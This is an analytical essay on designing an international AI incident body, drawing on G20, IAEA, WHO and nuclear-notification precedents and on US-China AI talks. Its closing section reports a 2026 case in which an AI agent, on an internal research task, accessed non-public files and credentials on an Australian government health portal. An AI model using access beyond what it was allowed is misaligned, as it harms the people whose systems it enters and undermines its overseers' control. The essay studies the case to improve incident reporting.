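The G20 usually responds to complaints about exclusion with outreach groups, through which businesses, scientists, trade unions and others send recommendations to governments. Companies in the host country run the business group, the B20, and this gave it some protection in 2026. South African firms and embassy staff planned to attend its November summit in Washington even though their government had not been invited to the G20 summit in Miami, according to UA.News' *South Africa moves on from U.S. G20 invitation snub* (2026). But an AI evaluator should not rely on a business group to pass on its warnings, since the group may include companies it tests. The national science academies, which have their own outreach group, would be a better partner, though neither group can add anything to the leaders' text.

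Longer mandates would do more for an AI body. The G20 asked the FSB to work on bank losses in 2013, and the FSB did not need a new request from each later presidency. The G20 could similarly ask an AI body to define serious incidents in the first year, test the reporting system in the second and carry out a review in the third. A longer mandate would not guarantee success. In 2020 the G20 adopted a plan for cheaper and faster payments between countries, with targets for the end of 2027, and by October 2025 the FSB thought members would probably miss them. Still, the plan has kept officials working on payments under presidencies with very different interests.

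A mandate of this kind would be hard to get before 2027. Britain might be more willing than the United States, since the British AI institute coordinates the network of national testers. But AI was not among the possible British priorities that an official listed to Reuters, which were debt, reform of the international financial system, private investment and development banks.

Reporting to the UN as well as the G20 would help the AI body survive a hostile or indifferent presidency. The G20 already has a similar arrangement in agriculture. After two surges in food prices, its agriculture ministers created the Agricultural Market Information System in 2011, with a secretariat at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in Rome. The staff and data stay there whichever country chairs the G20. The system covers large producers and importers outside the G20, such as Ukraine, Vietnam and Egypt,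 and publishes regular reports on the grain and soybean markets. In its Rapid Response Forum, senior officials can discuss a sudden shortage before governments start banning exports.

An AI body could likewise accept requests from the G20 but send its reports to the G20's members and the General Assembly on the same day. The United States, which voted against the UN's AI panel, might object to this arrangement, and the two audiences could make conflicting requests. The body should therefore take its mandate and budget from its own member states and treat G20 requests as optional extra work. If the next G20 presidency dropped AI from the agenda, the report would still reach every UN member.

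## Direct channels to governments

An AI body would need its own channels to individual governments, because a warning that reaches the Security Council or the G20 still has to reach the officials who can act on it. Permanent missions handle everyday business, reserved board seats give the most important governments a share in decisions, and national focal points exchange urgent messages with the organisation. Emergency lines connect capitals directly, and an international body may have no access to them.

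### Permanent missions

A permanent mission is a small embassy that a government accredits to an organisation rather than a country. Its diplomats attend meetings, negotiate drafts and carry letters to and from their capital. They would handle most of an AI body's routine contact with governments but would be too slow in an emergency. A message about a dangerous model would go through a diplomat and a foreign ministry before reaching the cyber security agency that could act on it.

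Missions also depend on the host country for visas. In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine to Geneva to hear him. If an AI body were based in the United States or China, the host would be able to decide which of the other country's experts could attend meetings.

Many small countries cannot afford a mission in every city that hosts an international organisation. Since 2011 the Commonwealth has run an office in Geneva where its small member states can share premises at a reduced rent. An AI body could offer similar premises at little cost compared with testing a model.

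### Seats for the most advanced states

Article VI of the IAEA's Statute reserves places on the Board of Governors for the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The outgoing Board designates 13 members each year, ten for their overall lead and three so that every region has its most advanced country on the Board. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Designated members have one vote each and no veto, so Russia and China could not stop the Board's report on Iran in September 2026.

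The Statute names no countries, so the list can change with the technology, but "most advanced" has always been partly a political judgement. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's place to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a much larger nuclear industry but was under apartheid. South Africa was secretly working on a nuclear bomb at the time. Its governor is very unlikely to have disclosed this to the Board, but the agency lost regular contact with a government it had good reason to watch.

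The whole assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization elects the "states of chief importance in air transport" to its council. In October 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia did not win enough votes to keep its seat. Elections give the other members a way to punish misconduct, but the members of an AI body could vote out a government whose developers the body most needed to observe.

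An AI board could rank countries by the computing power their companies use to train models, or by the number of models above an agreed level of capability. The United States and China would qualify for seats on any such measure. The founders should also make the number of seats easy to change. IAEA members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the Board to 43 members, but the amendment has not taken effect because too few countries have formally accepted it.

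### How the health regulations work

The WHO's International Health Regulations have the most developed system of focal points. The WHO's members adopted the current version in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and 196 countries are parties to it. Each country names a focal point, usually an office in its health ministry, that the WHO can reach at any hour. Countries can also reach the WHO's own contact points at any hour.

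An alert goes through these steps:

1. National authorities assess an urgent report within 48 hours.
2. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade.
3. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Four diseases, including SARS and smallpox, always require notification.
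4. If the WHO learns of an outbreak from another source, it can ask the government to verify the report, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours.
5. The WHO's Director-General takes advice from an expert committee and decides whether to declare an international emergency.

The 24-hour limit is less strict than it sounds, because the 24 hours begin only when the authorities finish their assessment. The regulations contain no penalty for missing it.

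### What happened in early 2020

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia. The WHO found the notice by monitoring public sources and did not first hear of the outbreak from China's focal point. It asked China to verify the report on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, apparently after the 24-hour limit. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by then, but the genome became public only when a scientist in Shanghai released it on 11 January.

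The WHO's expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and could not agree on whether COVID-19 was an emergency. The Director-General declared one on 30 January. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that he could have done so by 22 January. It also called February a lost month, because many governments waited to see what would happen. Delays in China and Geneva took up several weeks early in the epidemic, when time mattered most, but an earlier declaration would have done little in countries whose governments ignored the actual one.

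Prompt reporting can also harm the country that reports. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. A government that reported a dangerous AI model could expect others to block its developer's products. An AI agreement should therefore ask governments to justify such restrictions and review them after a few weeks.

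Taiwan has no focal point because it is not a party to the International Health Regulations. Its health officials emailed the WHO about the Wuhan cases on 31 December 2019 and later complained that the organisation had not passed their message on. An AI body that also left Taiwan out of its contact network would have no formal contact with the authorities that oversee Taiwan's chip makers.

### The 2024 amendments and the states that rejected them

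The WHO's members amended the regulations by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out their duties. They also required each country to name a national authority to coordinate the work at home. This addressed a weakness, because a focal point can be reachable at all hours and still have no power to get information from a hospital or another ministry.

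The amendments took effect automatically on 19 September 2025, except for countries that rejected them in time. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, arguing that they would infringe its sovereignty. Italy and Israel also rejected them. Some other governments lodged reservations or objections, in several cases because their parliaments had not finished considering the text. The WHO cannot order lockdowns under either version, so the American argument was legally weak, but the rejection still kept a major country out of the new rules.

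An AI treaty would benefit from amendments that apply to each government unless it objects, because definitions of dangerous capabilities will need frequent updates. But members may then follow different versions, as governments now do in health. It would be sensible to put the contact details, deadlines and reporting form in a part that no government can reject separately.

### The nuclear accident convention

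A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power plant had detected the radioactivity. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that summer, and it entered into force on 27 October.

| | International Health Regulations | 1986 Convention |
|---|---|---|
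| Trigger | Two of four questions, or a listed disease | A release that may cross a border and affect another state's radiological safety |
| Deadline | 24 hours after assessment | "Forthwith" |
| Recipient | The WHO | States that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, and the IAEA itself |
| Outside reports | The WHO can demand verification | No such procedure |
| Contact points | Open at all times | Open at all times |

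The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires countries to report accidents at civilian and military nuclear facilities, but makes reporting voluntary for accidents with nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would report those too.

Few accidents have tested the convention, and its record is mixed. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked governments whether they knew of a release, and none admitted to one. Scientists traced the likely source to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied responsibility. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the plant was the source. When the duty to report depends on harm to other countries, the country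 where an accident happens at first decides on its own whether others need to know.

Some countries instead err towards over-reporting. In June 2008 Slovenia alerted its neighbours and the EU to a coolant leak at its Krško nuclear plant that released no radioactivity, but the form Austria first received described the event as an exercise. The embarrassment passed quickly, and Austrians would surely have preferred a flawed alert to none.

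An international AI body should be able to require governments to answer its questions about a reported incident, as the World Health Organization can under the International Health Regulations, because it will often first hear of an incident from a victim or a journalist. It could also adopt the rule in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that lets a government notify the countries at risk directly, which saves time when an AI agent is already inside foreign computer systems.

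### Emergency lines between capitals

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teleprinter link, and operators tested it constantly. In 1988 the two countries added risk reduction centres, staffed around the clock, which exchanged notices of missile launches and other routine data. Through this regular contact, the staff learned each other's procedures before any crisis.

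The United States' direct channel to China has been less reliable. After a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February 2023, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

China and the United States held one round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold another until September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling the 2026 meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it, according to the Taiwanese news site udn.

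When Xi Jinping visited the White House later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical apart from their terms and the date of the next meeting.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
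| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The difference in terms is mostly political. Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text kept "artificial intelligence". The difference would matter more if a duty officer had to decide whether a fairly simple model that had disabled a port counted as "super intelligence".

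Bessent gave the fullest account of the American aims on 10 November, saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The direct channel would let each government alert the other to serious incidents. But neither has explained publicly who will staff it or what should happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. Without a clear threshold for alerts, each side can decide for itself that an incident is not serious.

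Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Bessent later told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is therefore weaker than the November 2024 understanding on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their published accounts.

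The exchange due by November had not taken place by the Shenzhen meeting. According to the udn report, both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date. The Chinese magazine Caixin still listed the meeting as due that month when it published a commentary by Gilad Abiri on 24 November. There is no public confirmation that it went ahead. A meeting on 27 November would have comfortably met the Chinese deadline, but would have met the American one only if "by" is read generously.

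Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks could help it, because both governments want those talks to continue and the officials already know each other. But it also makes the dialogue vulnerable to trade disputes. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the current goodwill. China has cut contact over unrelated disputes before, as in July 2024, when it suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

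No international body has a place in the dialogue or the channel. The announcements name only the two governments, and Trump's speech to the General Assembly that September makes an early invitation unlikely. A channel between the two governments would cover most of the leading developers, but it would not protect other countries that their systems might harm. For example, neither government would have to tell Australia if an American AI agent entered another Australian government website.

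An AI body could still be useful to the United States and China without joining their talks. It could draft a common scale for incident severity, which they could adopt without acknowledging that an outsider wrote it. Later they might agree to copy alerts to the body whenever a third country was at risk. This would be a modest step, and both countries already accept a similar arrangement under the 1986 Convention.

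### When a large funder leaves

The WHO illustrates the risk of depending on one government. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026 after the required year's notice. The United States had provided about 1.3 billion dollars for 2022 and 2023, roughly a sixth of the WHO's income. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a budget of 4.2 billion dollars for 2026 and 2027, 21 per cent less than the secretariat had first proposed, and the WHO cut more than a fifth of its posts.

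When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, Congress allowed it to withdraw only if it paid what it owed for the year it left. It left owing about 260 million dollars in dues, which the WHO has no means of collecting. A notice period helps with planning, but it does not guarantee that a departing member will pay for its final year.

UNESCO had more time to adapt to losing American funding. The United States stopped paying its dues, 22 per cent of the total, in 2011 because members had admitted Palestine. It left at the end of 2018, returned in 2023 and announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. By the time of that announcement, UNESCO had found other donors, and the American share had fallen to about 8 per cent of its resources.

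If an AI body copied the UN's scale of contributions, the United States would pay 22 per cent of the budget and China about 20 per cent. Their companies would also be the main subjects of its inspections. A director who had seen the WHO's job cuts might soften a report even if neither government asked for it or made an open threat.

A lower ceiling, perhaps 10 per cent for any member, would reduce this pressure, though middle-sized countries would have to pay more. The body could also build a reserve equal to a year's payment from its largest contributor. Reserved seats need separate treatment, since a government that pays less should keep its seat if its companies still lead the field.

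### Nothing to inspect

The best argument for giving the leading states privileges is that an AI body would have nothing to inspect if those states stayed out. The leading American and Chinese developers keep their most capable models on their own computers, so other governments could write an inspection manual but would have no way to use it. On this view, access to the models is worth reserved seats and a few financial concessions.

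The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has never entered into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its organisation in Vienna still runs about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. North Korea has not signed the treaty, but the organisation did not need its permission because the explosions shook the ground far beyond the country's border.

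Outsiders can also detect some AI risks, since anyone can test a model that a company sells to the public, and victims can report an attack. But nobody outside a laboratory can examine an unreleased model, or an agent that the company uses only internally, unless the company or its government agrees. The argument is therefore right about the systems that matter most for early warning, and it is also a reason to make the privileges conditional. A government should get a reserved seat only if it lets the body's evaluators examine its leading developers, and should lose the seat if it stops.

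The body should also put the right to inspect in a separate agreement with each government, so that the right continues if the government leaves the organisation. Under the IAEA's Statute, a member that withdraws keeps its obligations under projects it has agreed with the agency. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, but its safeguards agreement, which rested on a different treaty, remained in force. Inspectors were still at its main nuclear site when the government expelled them in December 2002.

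## Coordination between secretariats and overlapping mandates

Governments approve the agreements that link international organisations, but staff do most of the work under them. Article XI of the UN–IAEA agreement commits the agency to helping the UN avoid overlapping work and to joining the Administrative Committee on Coordination, where the heads of UN agencies had met since the 1940s. In 2001 that committee became the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination.

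### The Chief Executives Board

The Secretary-General chairs the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination, where about thirty heads of UN funds, specialised agencies and related organisations meet twice a year. The WTO's head is a member even though the WTO has only an exchange of letters with the UN, so an AI body would not need a full relationship agreement to get a seat. The OECD and WAICO have no seat.

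Two committees, one on management and one on programmes, prepare the decisions of the UN Chief Executives Board. They can agree on a common position, but slowly. In October 2024 the programme committee asked a team from 23 UN bodies to write a common approach to organised crime, and the committee approved the text a year later, according to the Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025). That would be too slow during an AI incident, but the committee could settle in advance which agency answers which questions.

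The Board cannot give its members orders because each answers to its own governing body. Governments protect this independence. The United Nations (2025) recorded one delegation's view that coordination was very important but that nobody should impose system-wide approaches on an organisation without its governing body's consent.

### The UN's working groups on AI

In October 2020 the programme committee created the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, led by the ITU and UNESCO. In 2022 the group wrote ten ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI. It also wrote a white paper on AI governance, which the committee approved in March 2024. More than fifty UN bodies belong to the group, according to the ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*.

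In spring 2025, the committee's chair announced that the group's mandate would end, explaining that the committee's groups were temporary and existed only for internal coordination. The General Assembly then asked the Secretary-General to use the group to support the new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, "within existing resources". The committee ended the mandate in October 2025, so governments had given the group a task shortly before it lost its parent committee, with no new money to carry it out. The ITU and UNESCO now run the group independently and provide its secretariat, as ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) explains.

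The ITU and UNESCO also help lead a UN subgroup on AI that follows up the Global Digital Compact and meets jointly with their older group. A task force under the management committee deals with the UN's own AI tools. The UN Chief Executives Board (2024) justified the task force partly by the risk that agencies would duplicate each other's efforts. Having three groups on related subjects also creates some duplication, though the joint meetings should limit it.

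The ITU counted 729 AI projects across the UN in 2024, compared with 406 in 2023. Some of the 80 per cent rise may reflect better reporting, and the count does not measure how many projects overlap. The ITU's list gives a contact for each project, which could be more useful than the total. If an AI body found a fault in a model that a refugee agency was using, it could use the list to find whom to contact.

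A new AI body should expect some resistance from the ITU and UNESCO. The ITU has more than 470 AI standards published or in preparation, and UNESCO has its own recommendation on AI ethics. Both coordinate the UN's work on AI while competing for a larger share of it.

### Agreements between two agencies

The IAEA has relationship agreements with eight agencies, according to its *Co-operation Agreements Between the Agency, the United Nations and Specialized Agencies*. The best known is its 1959 agreement with the WHO. Under that agreement, if either organisation plans a programme in which the other may have a substantial interest, it must consult the other "with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement".

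Anti-nuclear campaigners have long argued that this consultation clause lets the IAEA restrain the WHO's research on radiation. The WHO denies this, and the clause contains no veto. The two organisations' figures on Chernobyl show why the suspicion persists. In 2005 a forum that included both estimated that the accident might eventually cause up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. The WHO's own 2006 report estimated up to 9,000, because it also counted people with lower exposure. Both figures were honest, but the joint one was more reassuring. An AI body that accepts a duty to consult should exempt safety warnings from it and set a deadline for the other side's reply.

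Two agencies can also run an institution together. The IAEA opened a physics centre in Trieste in 1964 to train scientists from developing countries, and UNESCO became a co-manager in 1970. The IAEA lists five further documents extending or changing their first agreement, followed by new agreements in the 1990s, one of them with Italy, the host country. An AI training centre run by two agencies would probably also need its agreements extended and revised over time.

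### One food code with two parents

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the FAO and the WHO have run together since 1963, is a deeper arrangement. Its 188 member countries and the EU agree on limits for pesticide residues, additives and contaminants in food. The two directors-general decide how to split the cost. The FAO manages the budget, pays most of it, usually about four-fifths, and hosts the secretariat at its headquarters in Rome. Evaluators commissioned by the two organisations in 2002 wanted the WHO to contribute more.

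Governments that host the Commission's specialist committees pay for the meetings. China hosts those on additives and pesticide residues, and the United States hosts the one on food hygiene. This keeps the shared budget small, but it lets the hosts chair the committees and gives them some influence over the agenda.

The scientific work is separate from the negotiations. In the joint panel on pesticide residues, the FAO's experts estimate how much of a chemical remains on a crop when farmers use it properly, and the WHO's experts estimate how much a person can safely eat. The panel then compares the two figures. An AI arrangement could divide the work similarly, with one organisation measuring what a model can do and another estimating the damage misuse could cause.

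Sharing an institution has not prevented disputes. Since 1995 WTO law has presumed that national food rules based on Codex standards are compatible with trade law, which has given exporters much more to gain from those standards. That year the Codex Commission approved limits for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. In July 2012 it approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 to 67. The EU and China, which had opposed the ractopamine limits, had no rival UN food code to turn to but kept their bans under their own laws.

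Expert bodies linked to the same parent organisation can also appear to contradict each other in public. In March 2015 the WHO's cancer research agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. In May 2016 the joint panel on pesticide residues concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer through food. The cancer agency had asked whether the chemical could cause cancer at all, and the panel had asked whether it was likely to at the doses people eat. Many newspaper readers saw only a contradiction. In July 2023 the cancer agency and the joint panel on additives published their findings on the sweetener aspartame together and explained the difference. AI evaluators will have the same problem when one reports that a model can help make a weapon and another reports that the model's safeguards usually prevent this.

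### When organisations cooperate

Most statistical research on cooperation between international organisations concerns lenders. In *Pool or Duel?*, Clark (2021) asked why development banks sometimes combine money and expertise and sometimes compete. He argued that staff negotiate most cooperation arrangements with considerable freedom, but design them to suit the banks' most powerful members.

Clark's data cover 28 banks, with 5,747 observations, each for one pair of banks in one year. In *Supporting Information for “Pool or Duel?”*, Clark (2020) describes how he counted information-sharing agreements and jointly financed projects from annual reports, project documents and press releases. He measured political closeness mainly by how similarly the banks' leading members voted in the UN General Assembly, on a scale where the largest gap was 4.7 points. The table converts his results into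 percentages, treating them as coefficients from a standard count model. Each range covers six versions of the analysis, or five for shared membership.

| Difference between two banks | Information-sharing agreements | Jointly financed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Leading members one point further apart in UN voting | 20 to 32% fewer | 10 to 18% fewer |
| Shared membership ten percentage points higher | 11 to 51% more | 2% fewer to 66% more |
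| Leading members are formal allies | 31% fewer to 61% more | 12% fewer to 152% more |

Of the three measures in the table, only voting has an effect in the same direction every time. The effect on joint projects is also small in absolute terms. An average pair of banks financed 0.43 projects together each year, so an 18 per cent drop means about one project fewer in thirteen years. Clark attributes some of the odd results for alliances to missing data. He also found that more peaceful relations between the leading members were associated with more cooperation in every version of the analysis, but the association was no longer statistically significant when he removed pairs of banks led by the same country. Some of the apparent effect of peaceful relations may reflect the United States leading several banks.

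Clark also interviewed three current or former officials and surveyed 138 development staff, recruited through LinkedIn. He asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to work with imaginary organisations led by the United States, China or Russia. American leadership raised willingness to share information by about 0.9 points and willingness to finance projects jointly by about 1.1. Chinese leadership made no clear difference. The World Bank employed 51 of the respondents, so the preference for an American-led partner may partly reflect familiarity. Among those who finished the survey, willingness was slightly higher when the leading countries voted differently at the UN, the reverse of the pattern in the historical data.

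Other studies have widened the question:

- Carnegie and Clark (2020), in *Security Through Solidarity*, put forward the hypothesis that organisations share more information with each other when a populist leads one of their major members, because such leaders may withhold or distort what they report. If Washington stopped sending incident data, an AI body might likewise look to the EU's AI Office for it.
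- Bellezza and Kaya (2026) used data on climate projects from 2010 to 2021 to show that recipient countries benefit from dealing with well-connected donors. For a small country choosing an AI organisation to join, the organisation's links to others may therefore matter as much as its own programme. But climate donors hand out money, and AI evaluators mostly do not.
- Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, analysed 714 documents on AI from the UN, the OECD, the WTO and NATO, published up to March 2024, and found that the four approaches complemented each other. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, and half of the documents came from the OECD. Official documents tend to be polite about other organisations, and the study ends two years before WAICO's founding, so it says little about competition for members or influence.

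### What coordination costs

In 2007 eight countries, including Rwanda, Uruguay and Vietnam, began a trial to make UN agencies work together. The agencies in each country shared one leader, one programme and one budget framework. An independent evaluation in 2012 found moderate progress in reducing duplication but little in reducing transaction costs. Staff had to follow both the new joint procedures and those of their own headquarters.

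Since 2019 a separate network of coordinators has led the UN's country teams. The UNSDG (2026), the group of UN agencies that work on development, wrote that the coordinators' ability to bring people together adds value "well beyond the cost of coordination". The group published this self-assessment while the UN was trying to protect the network's funding. Global Observatory's *The UN’s Coherence Paradox* (2025) proposed independent audits of coordination, with consequences for leaders' performance ratings and budgets. It quoted former Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali's 1995 complaint that coordination had "to date proved difficult to achieve".

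Funding partly explains why coordination is so difficult. MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, has found that agencies expand their roles to attract money that donors have reserved for particular projects. It recommends more pooled funds, which would give agencies less reason to claim a subject that another already covers. Donors now favour AI, so the same incentive probably accounts for some of the UN's 729 AI projects.

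Coordination also needs its own staff. In 2012 the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN system's external inspectors, examined UN-Oceans, a loose group of agencies with marine programmes. It recommended clearer terms of reference and a small dedicated secretariat, and the General Assembly approved new terms the following year. The AI working group could face similar problems because, like UN-Oceans, it has left its parent committee and relies on its members for staff. Those members have fewer people to spare. UN revenue may fall by about 21 per cent between 2024 and 2027, and the workforce shrank by roughly 12 per cent in a single year, according to *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management* by FICSA, a federation of UN staff associations.

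### How states choose a forum

As international agreements multiply, their rules can overlap and sometimes conflict, as Alter and Meunier describe in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*. Governments can then take a question to the organisation most likely to give them the answer they want, a practice scholars call forum shopping.

Intellectual property is the classic example of states moving a subject from one organisation to another. In the early 1980s, patent talks at WIPO stalled because developing countries wanted looser obligations. The United States and its allies took the subject to the trade negotiations that began in 1986, where they could offer access to their markets in return, and the resulting agreement became WTO law in 1995. WIPO and the WTO signed their cooperation agreement only after that, and it did not reverse the move.

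An organisation can end up setting weaker conditions when the parties it deals with have an alternative. Diego Hernandez studied World Bank loans to African countries between 1980 and 2013 and reported in 2017 that the Bank attached about 15 per cent fewer conditions for every 1 per cent increase in Chinese aid. The effect is surprisingly large, and China may have favoured governments that the Bank already trusted, so competition probably does not explain all of it. Still, a developer that could choose between two AI evaluators would very likely ask the stricter one for easier terms.

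Supporters of liaison argue that it stops states from shopping around between organisations for a better deal. Clark writes that states lose this option when organisations pool their resources. The Kellogg Institute's *Cooperative Complexity*, a summary of Clark's later book, adds that this cooperation is politically efficient but may produce economically inefficient results. Sceptics answer that most liaison consists of meetings, which do not stop governments from choosing the organisation they prefer.

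The Chiang Mai Initiative, an East Asian currency fund, offers evidence for both views. A member in a crisis can draw 40 per cent of its allowance with only the region's approval, but it needs an IMF programme for the rest, so it cannot use the fund to avoid the IMF's conditions entirely. However, no government has ever drawn on the fund. In 2008, when members could draw a smaller share without an IMF programme, South Korea needed money most urgently and borrowed dollars from the US Federal Reserve, which did not require one. Linking the fund to the IMF stopped governments from playing one off against the other, but it did not stop South Korea from borrowing elsewhere.

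Exchanging documents or observers would not reduce forum shopping among governments, because neither organisation's decisions would depend on the other's. I therefore doubt that the UN's working groups on AI reduce it at all. They do save some staff from repeating each other's work, a smaller benefit that may still justify a few meetings a year.

### Overlap between the UN, the OECD and WAICO

Clark's findings suggest that WAICO and the OECD will not cooperate much. Their leading members, China and the United States, vote very differently at the UN, and the two bodies share few members. Only Brazil and Serbia are among both WAICO's 38 signatories and the 44 members of the OECD's AI partnership. Clark measures overlap by dividing the number of shared members by the number of states in either body, which gives about 0.03 here.

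The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank is a counterexample. China leads it and the United States never joined, yet it signed a co-financing agreement with the World Bank in April 2016, three months after it opened. Most of the projects it approved that year involved other development banks. But almost all its members also belonged to the World Bank, so the overlap between the two memberships was about 0.4 by 2020. Its members also included Britain, France and Germany, which wanted it to follow familiar standards. WAICO has no G7 members that could play this role.

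WAICO and the UN have much more in common, because all of WAICO's signatories can attend the Global Dialogue. Their staff could start by keeping a shared list of training courses, so that ministries are not invited to two similar ones. Scientific reports also need coordination. IISD's *UN80 Update Addresses Efforts to Reform Environmental Governance* (2026) describes a review that found that environmental science bodies rarely link their outputs. In AI, Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN's panel and also leads the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned in 2023. That link costs nothing, but it lasts only while he holds both posts.

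Forum shopping could do the most harm in evaluation. A developer whose model failed one body's test might take it to another and publish only the better result. Evaluators could prevent this without merging or agreeing on a single standard if each required developers to disclose every earlier evaluation of the same model and refused to publish a result until it had seen the others. WAICO and a Western evaluator might both accept such a rule, since each would want to know what the other had found.

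## One cross-border AI incident under three designs

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website, and the government did not hear of it until September. No international AI body was involved, so the case is a useful test of what such a body might have added.

### Eighty-three days

The website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, gives researchers figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* dates the access to 18 June, OpenAI's discovery of it to August and the notice to the government to 10 September. Emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November put the access at four or five in the morning on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside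 OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Both dates are right, because it was still 18 June in the United States. The gap between the access and the notice was about 83 days; counting from 18 June gives 84 because it combines an American date with an Australian one.

OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the access, in a review of past agent runs that it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but did not tell Australia for another 29 days. It then emailed an inbox that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard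 on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time, and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned to inform others "even with partial information". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

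The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But some early statements were wrong. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public apology later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. Marles described the agents' activity on three other government sites as "entirely normal", although the tabled documents show that the agent had first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from one of them. A reporting system therefore has to accept an incomplete first notice and require corrections.

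### Three imagined bodies

Suppose that one of three bodies had existed that summer.

The UN office is a subsidiary organ that the General Assembly has created by resolution to collect reports of AI incidents. Every UN member belongs to it. It most resembles the UN's directory of national contact points for cyber incidents, which opened in May 2024 and which governments join voluntarily.

The AI agency has its own treaty and board, and a relationship agreement with the UN modelled on the IAEA's. Members promise to make developers on their territory report incidents within 72 hours. Australia and the United States have both joined. The scenario also depends on the large assumption that Congress has written this reporting duty into American law.

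The G20 standards body is a Swiss association with a few dozen staff, working under a three-year request from the G20's leaders. It has written a reporting standard with the same 72-hour limit and reviews how members apply it. The standard becomes binding only when a government makes it law or a developer promises to follow it.

Under all three designs, OpenAI records the incident on 12 August, as it did in reality. The 72-hour limit would expire on 15 August, 26 days before the actual email. The regional organisation is the Pacific Islands Forum, whose 18 members include Australia.

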